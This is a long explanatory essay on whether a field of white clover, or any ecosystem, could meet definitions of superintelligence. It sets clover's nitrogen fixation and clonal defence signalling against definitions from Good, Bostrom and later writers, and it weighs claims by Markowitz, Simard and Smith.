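# Can a Field of Clover Be a Superintelligence? Applying the Definition to Ecosystems and Other Distributed Systems

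## What is being claimed about clover, forests and other ecosystems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most discussion of it is about future computer systems, but some writers hold that it has existed for a very long time in forests, slime moulds, companies or the living planet as a whole. These are all distributed systems, whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts with no central controller. A field of white clover is a good test case because it is ordinary farmland and biologists understand it well. Bacteria in the clover's roots also turn nitrogen from the air into compounds that plants can use, which people can't do without machinery.

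### The clover field

White clover (*Trifolium repens*) is a low perennial legume, related to peas and beans. *Diversity Analysis of Global White Clover (Trifolium repens L.) Germplasm* traces its origin to hybridisation in ice-age refuges around the Mediterranean, from which it spread across Europe, western Asia and North Africa. Farmers now plant an estimated three to four million hectares of it a year, according to *Optimization of Protocols for the Induction of Callus and Plant Regeneration*. They often mix it with grasses such as perennial ryegrass.

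The plant spreads by runners, stems that creep along the ground and put down roots as they go. This way, one seedling can grow into a whole patch of genetically identical plants, called a clone. Some of these plants may stay joined by their runners while others have separated. Clover mostly needs pollen from a different plant to make seed, and bees carry that pollen.

Farmers value clover largely because of bacteria in its roots. Every plant needs nitrogen to make protein, and nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the air, but plants cannot use the gas because the two atoms in each molecule are bound too tightly. The soil bacterium *Rhizobium leguminosarum* lives in small swellings on clover roots, called nodules, where the plant supplies it with sugars. The bacteria use an enzyme, nitrogenase, to turn nitrogen gas into ammonia, which the plant can use to make protein. Biologists call this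 process nitrogen fixation.

The partnership does not always work well. *Genome sequence of the clover symbiont Rhizobium leguminosarum bv. trifolii strain CC275e* notes that strains of the bacterium vary greatly in their ability to form nodules on white clover. It also reports that legumes, mostly white clover, fix an average of 185 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year in New Zealand's flatter pastures. That is less than a third of the 600 to 700 kg that *Prospects for Trifolium Improvement Through Germplasm Characterisation and Pre-breeding in New Zealand* estimates white clover could in principle fix.

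No person can do any of this unaided, but industry can with the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen over a catalyst at roughly 400 to 500 °C and very high pressure. Making fertiliser this way takes about 2% of the world's primary energy supply, according to *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth*. In a clover root, the reaction runs at soil temperature on energy the leaves captured from sunlight. It still takes a lot of the plant's energy, because nitrogenase uses at least sixteen molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every molecule of nitrogen it splits.

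The grass in the field competes with the clover for light, water and root space. It also takes up nitrogen that the clover leaves in the soil, so the clover fertilises its main competitor. One could describe this as cooperation, exploitation, or two plants growing next to each other, and much of the argument about intelligent ecosystems depends on choosing between descriptions like these.

### Ecosystems and collective intelligence

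An ecosystem is the organisms of a place together with the physical surroundings they exchange matter and energy with. In the clover field, that includes the clover, grass, bacteria, bees, worms, sheep, soil and air. Ecosystems are only one of many kinds of distributed system. A sand dune is another kind, though nobody thinks it has solved a problem. The wind moves the grains and the grains push against each other, which forms a large, regular, moving shape that no grain controls.

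Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, at any level, through the interaction of its members. Even a committee that solves easy problems slowly has some. The members need not communicate directly. Loi's slides *Are Forests Intelligent?*, from a doctoral project on collective intelligence in forests, discuss stigmergy, a form of indirect coordination in which one action leaves a trace in the surroundings that prompts a later action. Ants that lay and follow scent trails are the textbook example. In a pasture, clover enriches the soil, which makes the grass grow faster, and this arguably fits the definition too. But the grass would respond the same way to a bag of fertiliser, so stigmergy alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

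### What the advocates say

Eric Markowitz, a partner at the investment firm Nightview Capital who writes a column for Big Think, makes a very strong version of the claim. He begins with a slime mould that grew a network resembling the railways around Tokyo, then asserts that the planet is "already saturated with superintelligent systems". He writes that water has intelligence because it adapts to its container, gets round obstacles and, given enough time, carves canyons. He says trees have it because they share nutrients underground and warn their neighbours of threats, and that even rocks have "a form of wisdom" because they endure and do not destroy themselves.

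Markowitz is criticising the AI industry, which in his view spends enormous sums on copying one narrow form of human intelligence while ignoring much older forms. He was a little more careful when he summarised the essay for his newsletter, writing that the slime mould "might just be more 'intelligent' than a human". The economist Glen Weyl made a similar claim about corporations, democracies and religions in a talk that the Harvard Gazette covered in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

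Suzanne Simard, a forest ecologist at the University of British Columbia, has done far more than Markowitz to popularise the idea of an intelligent forest, though she claims less. She made her name with experiments on carbon moving between birch and fir trees through fungi that link their roots. In *The Intelligent Forest*, an extract from her 2021 book that the magazine Noema published, she reasons from these relationships to the whole system. Trees, fungi and animals constantly respond to one another, she argues, and their responses produce adaptation and resilience in a complex, self-organising system. She compares it to an orchestra, a family, and a brain whose neurons together produce thought, and concludes that such systems have "the hallmarks of intelligence". The wording matters to her because she thinks the older picture of forests as inert and predictable has helped to justify exploiting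 them.

Her wording shifts from one occasion to another. In Scientific American's *‘Mother Trees’ Are Intelligent*, an interview from the same year, she calls "intelligent" "the most analogous word" in English for what she observes in the ecosystem, which suggests a metaphor. But in the same answer she says that the system has all the characteristics of intelligence, including perception, learning and memory. Asked about memory, she points to tree rings, whose width and density preserve the growing conditions of past years, and to the DNA of seeds. A tree ring does hold a record of a wet year, but so does a layer of mud at the bottom of a lake, and one would want to know what the tree does with the record before calling it a memory.

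She is blunter in Nautilus' *Never Underestimate the Intelligence of Trees*, where she lists hallmarks of intelligence (a network, communication, perception, memory, learning, behaviour that changes with experience) and says that plants have it. In her 2026 book, *When the Forest Breathes*, she still argues that forests communicate and collaborate through fungal networks, according to Undark's 2026 review. Talking about that book with Vaughan-Lee in *The Scaffolding of Life*, she said that the forest "is an intelligent system" with the genetic knowledge to "rewire itself". She does not call a forest superintelligent in any of these pieces, nor does she describe water or rocks as intelligent.

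According to McBain (2026), in *'My ideas are a little revolutionary'*, other ecologists question whether fungi are the main way nutrients pass between plants, and whether Simard underplays competition. Some of the hostility is about language at least as much as data. The film-maker Su Rynard (2026) reports in *Understory* that critics told Paco Calvo, a philosopher who works on plant cognition, that his work would "confuse and mislead the general public". Rynard firmly supports Calvo and Simard. She adds that Simard, worn out by the criticism, has decided to do no further research in the field and has stopped taking on graduate students.

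### Impressive, intelligent, superintelligent

Going from "the field does something remarkable" to "the field is intelligent" requires an argument, and going from there to "the field is superintelligent" requires another, though both are easy to skip.

Nitrogen fixation shows that a field of clover does something remarkable. Simard makes a similar claim when she tells McBain that trees, plants and algae capture carbon "much more effectively than anything we can possibly create ourselves". One can accept or dispute that comparison with human technology without taking a view on whether trees think.

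Calling the field intelligent is a claim about how it produces its results. Nitrogen fixation is a poor example of intelligence, because purified nitrogenase in a test tube will also turn nitrogen into ammonia if it is supplied with ATP and a source of electrons, and nobody considers the test tube intelligent. So if the field is intelligent, the intelligence has to lie somewhere other than in the chemistry. A defender of the claim would probably point to how legumes regulate the process. They form fewer nodules when the soil already holds plenty of nitrogen, and so put fewer resources into bacteria they don't need. This is a much better candidate, because the response depends on the circumstances and suits them. Whether it is enough depends on what intelligence requires, and people disagree widely about that.

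Superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans across a wide range of abilities. LessWrong's *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's early definition, from 1997, of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. A pasture that fixed nitrogen ten times better than any factory would have beaten humans at only one task, and not obviously an intellectual one. A persuasive case that clover is intelligent would therefore leave open whether it is superintelligent, although a field that is not intelligent at all cannot be superintelligent.

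Markowitz moves from intelligence to superintelligence in a single sentence, writing that once people start noticing the intelligence in the natural world, they will realise that superintelligent systems are everywhere. The essay offers few comparisons to support the "super". The slime mould took a day to produce a network that took people a century, and rocks last longer than we do. The mould at least solved a problem that human engineers also worked on, but the durability of rocks has nothing to do with solving problems, unless one already counts lasting a long time as a kind of intelligence.

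### Claims about forests and proposals about words

Someone who says that a forest is intelligent may be making a literal claim, that the forest has what we ordinarily mean by intelligence, or may be proposing that we use the word more broadly. Markowitz is perhaps doing the second. Astronomers made a similar change in 2006 when they redefined "planet", and Pluto lost its status although nothing about Pluto had changed. Observations and experiments can count against the literal claim but cannot refute the proposal, which we have to judge by whether the new usage would be clearer or more useful than the old.

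Markowitz fairly openly wants a new usage. He says that humanity needs to "radically reimagine the shape and language of intelligence", and suggests that intelligence may depend on how deeply one is connected to something, not how quickly one can compute it. A forest might do very well by that standard. But under this usage, the claim that the planet is full of superintelligent systems doesn't conflict with anything AI researchers believe, because they use "superintelligent" to mean something else. The claim startles readers because they assume the old meaning, but it is defensible, if at all, only under the new one.

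The remark about water has another problem. Every liquid takes the shape of its container, so if that is a sign of intelligence, no liquid could lack it. I doubt that anyone learns anything about water from being told that it is intelligent.

It is harder to tell whether Simard means her claim literally. "The most analogous word" suggests an analogy, while "plants do have intelligence" is a literal claim. She may mean different things on different occasions, or she may think the analogy is so close that the literal claim is also true. Her list of hallmarks is useful either way, because readers can check each one separately.

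Adee, in *A Radical New Proposal For How Mind Emerges From Matter*, describes scientists and philosophers who see the dispute over what deserves to be called intelligent as a distraction, and would rather look for basic elements of intelligence common to all life. On this approach, clover presumably has some of those elements, and the interesting questions are which ones and how much. That seems a reasonable way to do biology, but it gives little support to calling a field of clover superintelligent, because superintelligence is a claim about how much intelligence something has and across how many kinds of problem.

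### The questions to settle, in order

Judging whether a field of clover is a superintelligence requires answering several questions. It helps to answer them in this order, because a vague answer to an early question makes later answers impossible to check.

1. What does "superintelligence" mean? The definition has to stay the same from the beginning of the argument to the end.
2. What is the system? It could be a single clone, all the clover, the clover with its bacteria, or the entire field including the bees and perhaps the farmer. The bacteria do the nitrogen fixing, so clover without them gets no credit for it.
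3. Does the system pursue goals? That is, do we predict its behaviour better by assuming that it selects actions for their outcomes than by assuming some simpler mechanism?
4. Does it learn, in the sense that past events change its later behaviour for the better?
5. How well does it perform, on how wide a range of problems, and compared with what? The baseline might be one of the system's own parts, one human, the best human or the best human organisation.
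6. If someone does apply the label, does any sound conclusion follow from it, about clover or about anything else?

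## Choosing a definition of superintelligence

Writers have defined "superintelligence" in at least six ways since the 1960s. A field of clover fails nearly all of these definitions, but some failures are much more informative than others. A definition that admits only machines, for example, excludes clover regardless of what it can do. For each definition, it helps to ask what kind of thing can qualify, whom it must outperform, on how wide a range of tasks, and by how much, because authors often leave at least one of these vague.

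### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with one person at a time. The word "all" makes the definition very strict, because a machine that beat everyone at every intellectual activity except one would not qualify.

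Good wrote the definition to support an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses us at all intellectual activities can design better machines than we can. Those machines could design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good's definition is narrower than this argument requires, because the machine only has to surpass us at designing machines. A machine that did so could start the same process even if it were hopeless at conversation.

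Clover is not a machine in any ordinary sense. Even if we read "machine" as "system", the field would have to far surpass the cleverest person at proving theorems, planning journeys and arguing legal cases, and it does none of these things. A pasture also has no obvious counterpart to the intelligence explosion. White clover does improve from one commercial variety to the next, but plant breeders design the new varieties.

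### Bostrom's early definition, and why he left out companies

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) keeps the comparison with the best human minds, in "practically every field", but applies it to any "intellect", not only to machines. The intellect could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers, cultured brain tissue "or what have you". The definition also leaves open whether the intellect is conscious.

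Bostrom's definition doesn't support the most obvious objections to clover, that it has neither neurons nor silicon and that it presumably feels nothing. The field's many separate parts don't disqualify it either, since a network of computers has those too.

He nevertheless excludes companies and the scientific community by name. He grants that they can do things no individual can, but says they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, he says, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

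A company has press officers and a telephone line, but whoever answers the telephone talks using one human brain, and the rest of the company contributes very little during the call. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, makes a similar point about the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum from one of its shops, an employee can step in as quickly as any person guarding their own gum, but the company as a whole does no extra thinking at that moment. Whatever intelligence it has went into hiring, training and procedures months or years earlier. Grace thinks companies, governments and academic fields are typically slow in this way compared with their own members.

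The claim that companies are not intellects is harder to assess, because Bostrom does not define "intellect". He can't mean that an intellect has to be conscious or a single physical object, because his definition leaves both open. Perhaps he means that the parts have to work together closely and quickly enough for the whole to think about one thing at a time, as networked computers might and a company mostly doesn't. Or he may be using the word in its ordinary sense. In that case, the exclusion is partly a matter of convention, and an advocate of intelligent forests could fairly ask why anyone should follow it.

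The objection about performance doesn't have this weakness, because we can list fields and compare how a company or a pasture does in each with how a person does. It is also much the stronger objection to clover. Bostrom thinks even the scientific community falls short in too many fields, and it proves theorems, designs vaccines and predicts eclipses, none of which clover can do. Clover plants joined by their runners are arguably more tightly integrated than the employees of any company, which could help them count as an "intellect", but a jellyfish is more tightly integrated still, and nobody takes that as evidence of great intelligence.

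Sheer size doesn't help either. Most of Bostrom's paper is a forecast of when computers would match the brain, and he estimates the brain's capacity by multiplication:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The roboticist Hans Moravec had started from the retina and arrived at 10¹⁴, a thousand times less. But Bostrom says that a superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. For a system that works like a brain, this means suitable learning rules, a good initial structure and a rich flow of sensory input.

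By Bostrom's reasoning, we can't conclude anything about a pasture's intelligence from the number of bacteria in its soil until someone explains what problem the bacteria solve together and how. Admirers of ecosystems sometimes argue from the number of parts and connections. A gram of fertile soil holds something like a billion bacteria, so the top ten centimetres of a hectare of pasture hold very roughly 10¹⁸, or ten million for every neuron in a human brain.

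### The 2014 definition and its three forms

Most people now quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, which requires greatly exceeding human "cognitive performance" in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition drops the earlier mention of creativity, wisdom and social skills, and replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", which readers usually take to mean the best individual human in each domain.

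"Of interest" is vague because Bostrom doesn't say whose interest counts. An advocate of clover could propose fixing nitrogen, covering bare ground and surviving sheep as domains, and the field would do very well in all of them. The words "cognitive performance" are meant to rule this out. So is the book's example of the chess program Deep Fritz, which Bostrom says is not a superintelligence because it is clever only within chess. Fritz played better than nearly everyone alive at a game long treated as a test of intellect, but it still fails the definition because its abilities are too narrow, and clover would fail for the same reason.

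Bostrom then distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He imagines a simulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals, which giving the animals more time would not close.

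Clover does not qualify as either of these. By definition, a speed superintelligence must be able to do everything a human mind can do, and clover can't. Clover is also slower than a human mind, since it takes days to adjust its growth to shade.

A collective superintelligence looks more promising. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that follows Bostrom's book, defines it as a system made up of "a large number of smaller intellects" whose overall performance "across many very general domains" vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. A field contains a large number of organisms, but whether a clover plant or a soil bacterium counts as a small intellect depends on how broadly one defines an intellect. Biologists who look for basic elements of intelligence in all living things might well accept a bacterium as a very small one.

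Even if they are right, the collective still has to perform well across many very general domains, and nitrogen fixation, the field's best achievement, helps little with that. Grace explains in a summary of the chapter that collectives are especially good at tasks that can be split into pieces and done in parallel. Nitrogen fixation is about as parallel as a task can be, since each nodule runs the same reaction and twice as many working nodules fix about twice as much nitrogen. Grace compares ways of being more intelligent to ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Adding nodules is like baking more cakes, because it increases the field's output but doesn't enable the field to do anything that a smaller one couldn't.

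Adding members often fails to help, even when the members are people. Grace gives the example of searching for one fact on the internet. A person who ran ten times faster would finish in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would finish only slightly sooner than one. In a comment on her post, Phil Goetz used four lists of important advances to estimate that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen roughly as fast, which would mean that total output stayed about level.

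Goetz blamed bad organisation, particularly scientists' inability to notice and spread one another's best work. Others in the thread thought it more likely that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said each experiment he could publish was much harder than the one before. Goetz offered his data only by email, and counts of "significant" advances depend heavily on who compiles the list, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On either explanation, though, one can't infer a collective's intelligence from the number of its members.

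### A threshold that moves

The definition of collective superintelligence also changes the comparison. The general definition compares a system with humans, but a collective has to outstrip "any current cognitive system", and Bostrom explains in the book that "current" means the early twenty-first century. He recognizes that this makes the standard relative. He notes that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago, and so allows that humanity today "could be regarded as approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline".

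Read literally, this definition excludes everything that already exists, because an existing system, if it is cognitive at all, is a current cognitive system and cannot vastly outstrip itself. The field of clover therefore fails, as do Google, the Catholic Church and humanity as a whole. Markowitz's claim that superintelligent systems are already everywhere can't be true of collectives in this sense. But this objection is unfair to him, because it depends only on the word "current" and not on what collectives can do. The definition is better read as "any *other* current cognitive system". The field would then have to do vastly better than all of humanity working together.

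Grace raised the problem in her reading group, which discussed the book on the forum LessWrong in 2014. She found it strange that the threshold depends on the kind of entity and on the date. If "superintelligent" means one level of ability for a computer and another for an organisation, or a level that keeps rising, it is hard to see how the concept can be useful in an argument. She added that if something special will happen when an AI reaches a certain level, we should at first sight expect something similar when an organisation reaches it.

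Another member of the group replied that Bostrom's definitions are rough. According to this reply, he mainly worries that people might build something other than humanity that could vastly outperform the entire human race at arbitrary tasks, and that nobody could stop it. Walmart and South Korea can each do more kinds of things than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincible or to improve itself explosively, so Bostrom has little reason to care what we call them. The date also matters, because power is relative. An AI built in 2100 that was far more intelligent than the people of 2014, but much less intelligent than the people of 2100, would not threaten anybody.

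Grace wasn't fully satisfied. She wanted to know why organisations should be unlikely to improve explosively, since the usual arguments for an intelligence explosion include no requirement that the system be software. She asked whether the only reason was that organisations had been superintelligent for some time without exploding. She thought there was probably a good answer, but that someone still had to give it.

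The reply explains convincingly what Bostrom cares about, and it makes the moving baseline seem much less strange, since whether an army is overwhelming also depends on which army it faces. But it does not fix the definition. The reply's author hardly tries to, and concedes that it is difficult to define superintelligence in a way that excludes governments, corporations and humanity as a whole. Grace's complaint about different standards for different kinds of entity still holds. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom uses "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above the combined abilities of present-day humanity, which fits the concern described in the reply much better than the general definition does.

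The exact threshold for superintelligence may not matter very much for AI. The entry on superintelligence in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), says that most alignment problems should appear before full superintelligence. It recommends naming the particular ability that causes a given problem, because superintelligence is usually enough to cause the problem but rarely necessary. People can therefore warn about AI without a precise threshold, but anyone arguing that clover is superintelligent needs one, because they are claiming that clover has passed it.

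### Definitions in current use

Recent definitions mostly follow Bostrom's, but the differences matter more for a field of clover than for a computer. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from about 2016, defines a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". This definition is easy to remember, but it depends on what "intelligent" means, and under Markowitz's broader usage a forest may qualify. Bostrom's definition is harder to satisfy by redefining "intelligent" because it compares performance domain by domain.

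*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do. It has five performance levels above "no AI", from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than every human). Each level has a narrow and a general version, and only a general system at the top level counts as an artificial superintelligence. The paper listed no such system, but it classed some narrow systems as superhuman, including Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

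Morris and colleagues count only cognitive tasks, so a field of clover does not qualify as a narrow superhuman system like AlphaFold just because it makes ammonia, which is a physical task. AlphaFold shows why this restriction is sensible. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which biologists had found extremely difficult for half a century. Living cells have folded proteins correctly for billions of years, but a cell doesn't solve that prediction problem by folding a protein. For the same reason, making ammonia in a root nodule doesn't count as solving a problem in chemistry.

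The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories are worried about systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human taken separately or all of them working together. These are very different standards, since no individual could have built the Large Hadron Collider. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a field of clover, because it performs worse than the average ten-year-old on nearly every cognitive task.

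In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction is guessing what one will observe before observing it, and steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering, except problems that humans already solve about as well as possible.

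Of the current definitions, the one based on steering and prediction offers the most support for calling clover a superintelligence. A legume that forms fewer nodules in nitrogen-rich soil might be steering its growth towards a useful outcome, and a plant that closes its leaves before nightfall might be predicting the dark. Both descriptions are open to challenge. Even if they are correct, clover steers and predicts in only a handful of ways, and the definition requires almost every kind of steering and prediction.

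### Smith's argument that superintelligence is already here

Like Markowitz, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks superintelligence already exists, but he means AI. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a 2026 post from his newsletter Noahpinion, he starts with how people have changed what they call intelligence. A century ago, he says, most people would probably have included fast calculation and a good memory. Then computers became far better than us at both, and people stopped counting these abilities as intelligence because they were so narrow. The word came to mean whatever machines still couldn't do, such as recognising patterns, reasoning and using language.

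Even the narrow machines helped with research. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a set of cases too large to check by hand and had a computer check them. Smith says that in the 2020s computers learned to do most of the kinds of cognitive work that only humans could do before, such as using language, doing mathematics and writing software. He thinks this includes theoretical physics, since mathematics is a language with very formal rules. That inference is a little hasty, because physicists also need experiments to find out which mathematics describes the world.

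He admits that the intelligence of AI is "jagged", meaning that people are still better at some things. But our superiority over animals is jagged too. Chimpanzees, he writes, beat us at game theory and have better working memory, and his pet rabbit can tell sounds apart much better than he can. (The memory result is doubtful, since psychologists later found that people who practised as much as the chimpanzee could match it.) We still consider humans smarter than rabbits, so a few gaps shouldn't stop us from calling AI superintelligent.

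This is a good argument against anyone who, like Good, requires a superintelligence to outperform humans at everything. It has less force against Bostrom, whose "virtually all" already allows for exceptions. To satisfy Bostrom's definition, Smith would have to show that the gaps are few and that in most other domains AI is *greatly* better than the best humans, not just able to do the work. His case looks strongest when one counts computers' long-standing advantages in speed and memory along with their new abilities.

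Smith's argument that AI can be superintelligent despite gaps would not help Markowitz make the same claim for clover. Smith excuses a few failures in a system that succeeds at most kinds of mental work, whereas an advocate of clover would have to excuse failure at nearly all of it. The field is more like a rabbit, which hears better than Smith but which he doesn't call superintelligent. He does say that we might pay chimpanzees and rabbits for their services if we could make contracts with them. Farmers already do something like this with clover when they spread phosphate on a pasture and get nitrogen in return, but it makes sense to pay for help even from something less intelligent than oneself.

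In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) draws a much larger conclusion, that humanity's future is now mostly out of its control. He begins with the same rabbit, which had accidentally bitten his finger, and observes that a tiger would have killed him. The tiger is more dangerous, though like the rabbit it is no more intelligent than Smith. People can argue about how dangerous a system is without first agreeing on whether to call it superintelligent.

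### The definition to use for clover

Bostrom's general definition of 2014 is the fairest to apply to a field of clover. It does not require a machine, as Good's does, or exclude everything that already exists, as the definition of collective superintelligence does. It also requires ability across many domains, which excludes pocket calculators and chess programs. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of general ability in 2007, and others exist, but Bostrom's wording is precise enough to begin with.

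The definition leaves "intellect" undefined, so whether a field of clover is one remains open until we know whether the field pursues goals and learns. It also doesn't specify which humans to use for comparison, so anyone who makes the comparison should state whether they mean an ordinary person, the best person in each domain or the best organisation.

The word "superintelligence" must keep the same meaning throughout an argument. A collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to outperform humanity. Humanity outperforms any single person, but that does not make it a collective superintelligence in this sense. So the example of humanity doesn't show that a pasture, because it is also a collective, is the kind of thing that can be superintelligent today.

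The last column of the table lists what we can tell clover lacks under each definition before anyone tests it for goals or learning. It omits requirements that depend on those tests, such as "intellect" and "mind".

| Definition | What it requires | What clover lacks on its face |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine; far better than the cleverest person; all intellectual activities | Being a machine; nearly every intellectual activity |
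| Bostrom, 1998 | An intellect of any physical make-up; much smarter than the best human brains; practically every field | Scientific creativity, general wisdom, human social skills and most other fields |
| Bostrom, 2014, general | An intellect; greatly better than humans; virtually all domains of interest | Range; a cognitive task on which it beats people |
| Bostrom, 2014, speed | Everything a human intellect can do, much faster | The human repertoire; speed |
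| Bostrom, 2014, quality | At least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter | Speed; superior thinking |
| Bostrom, 2014, collective | Many smaller intellects; vastly better than any current cognitive system; many very general domains | Range; superiority to humanity as a whole |
| *Superintelligence FAQ* | A mind; much more intelligent than any human | Greater intelligence than a human, unless one redefines the word |
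| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Better than every human; a wide range of cognitive tasks | Range; credit for physical tasks such as fixing nitrogen |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Significantly better than all humans; essentially all cognitive tasks | Nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A mind; much better than any human; almost every sort of prediction and steering | Almost every sort of prediction and steering |
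| Smith, 2026 (a standard implied by his argument) | Most kinds of human cognitive work, with some gaps, plus abilities far beyond ours | Most kinds of human cognitive work |

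## Deciding whether a field of clover is one system

People can call almost anything a system for some purpose. A soil scientist who works out how much nitrogen enters and leaves a pasture can reasonably treat the whole field as one system. But for the field to be a superintelligence, some particular thing has to be solving the problems. Otherwise an advocate can credit "the field" with the nitrogen supplied by the bacteria, the warning signals sent by the clover and the pollination done by the bees.

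The smallest candidate is one plant, or ramet, which is a single rooted piece of runner with its own leaves. The next is the clone, then all the clover in the field, which consists of many clones, and finally the whole field, including its grass, bacteria, fungi and insects.

There are three useful tests. Information flows between parts if an event in one changes what another does. Parts share a fate if they tend to thrive or die together. Selection acts on a whole if wholes differ, reproduce and pass on their differences, conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Parts can then evolve features that help the whole even at some cost to themselves. The candidates do very differently:

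| Candidate | Information flow | Shared fate | Selection on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | Yes, through its sap | Yes | Partly, since it is usually a piece of a clone |
| One clone | Yes, while its runners last | Yes, while its runners last | Yes |
| All the clover | Little evidence | Weak, because clones compete | Weak at best |
| The whole field | Some, between neighbours | Weak, because some members gain when others die | No evidence |

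### Caterpillars on joined clover plants

The best evidence that the clone is one system comes from an experiment published in 2006 by a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen. The group let caterpillars of the beet armyworm, a moth, feed on one plant in a chain joined by a runner. It then offered other caterpillars a choice between a leaf from an undamaged plant on the same runner and a leaf from an unattacked chain. They tended to prefer the leaf from the unattacked chain, so something had passed along the runner and made the undamaged plant less good to eat.

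Damage to an older plant normally protected the younger ones nearer the growing tip, but damage to a younger plant did nothing for the older ones. Clover sap carries sugar from leaves with a surplus to parts that are still growing, and the signal apparently travels with it. When the researchers reversed the main flow of sap by shading the base of the runner, the older plants received the signal too.

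*Timing of induced resistance in a clonal plant network* (Gómez, van Dijk and Stuefer, 2010) measured how long the response takes. The researchers used 240 cuttings of four wild Dutch genotypes. They enclosed two leaves on half of the cuttings in a dish with cabbage moth caterpillars for 24, 38 or 51 hours, and fitted an empty dish to the rest. After 24 and 38 hours, caterpillars showed no measurable preference between undamaged leaves from the two groups. After 51 hours, undamaged leaves from the attacked cuttings were 52% less palatable, judging by how much the caterpillars ate.

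In a second experiment, with 80 cuttings, the researchers followed the response for four weeks. Seven days after the attack, caterpillars ate six times as much of the control leaves as of the others. After 28 days they still ate twice as much, though by then the difference came mainly from one genotype. None of the plants that supplied these leaves had existed during the attack, so the protection extended to new growth.

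These are greenhouse results, and the researchers did not know what the signal was. They chose the four genotypes because all four had responded in an earlier screening, so we can't tell from these figures how common the response is in a pasture. Clover's sap also runs in fairly separate strands, and the team tested only leaves on the same strand as the worst damage. Other plants on the same runner may get a weaker signal or none.

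The response slows the clover's growth but can protect it from caterpillars. When the Nijmegen group grew clover without further caterpillars, plants that had switched on their defences added 7% fewer new plants to the main runner. When the group released caterpillars, up to 44% of the plants on defended runners escaped damage, compared with 22% on undefended ones.

The distribution of the damage is more relevant to whether the clover is one system. Caterpillars strongly prefer young clover leaves. After an attack elsewhere on the runner, they did much less damage to the young plants and slightly more to the mature ones. This is slightly worse for the mature plants but better for the clone, which grows from its young tips. Gómez, Onoda and colleagues suggest in *Systemic induced resistance* (2008) that the defence spreads risk across the clone. We would expect this pattern if selection had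 acted on clones, but a signal that simply followed the sap might also protect the young plants most.

Stuefer told the EU's research news service that clover plants "talk" through their networks, and compared the networks to military early-warning systems, according to CORDIS's *Clever plants log on to chat network to send warning signals*. But the warning takes about two days and travels only where the sap flows, so a single rice plant is a closer parallel. *Insect Herbivory on Main Stem Enhances Induced Defense of Primary Tillers* found that damage to a rice plant's main stem strengthens defences in its side shoots, which we regard as parts of one plant rather than individuals warning one another. The signal that passes along a clover runner may be similar, which is a good reason to treat the joined plants as one organism.

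### How long a clone stays joined

The physical connection seems to matter more than the shared genes. *Physiologically-mediated self/nonself root discrimination in Trifolium repens has mixed effects* describes an experiment with pairs of clover plants in single pots. Some pairs were still joined, some had been cut apart for varying lengths of time, and some came from different clones. The joined pairs grew less root than any of the others, including the genetically identical pairs that had been cut apart. This was presumably because the joined plants were not competing for the same soil.

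In a grazed pasture, the connections within a clover plant don't last. Brock, Albrecht and colleagues (2000), in *Morphology of white clover during development from seed to clonal populations*, followed eight varieties from seed. The original plants were largest at one year old, when they spread 25 cm on average, though a few reached a metre. Some had begun to break up at nine months, when their central taproots and first runners died. From the twelfth month, about 6% of the original plants broke up each month, and by the third year none were left. The independent pieces in the later population were a quarter to a fifth of the size of the original plants at their peak.

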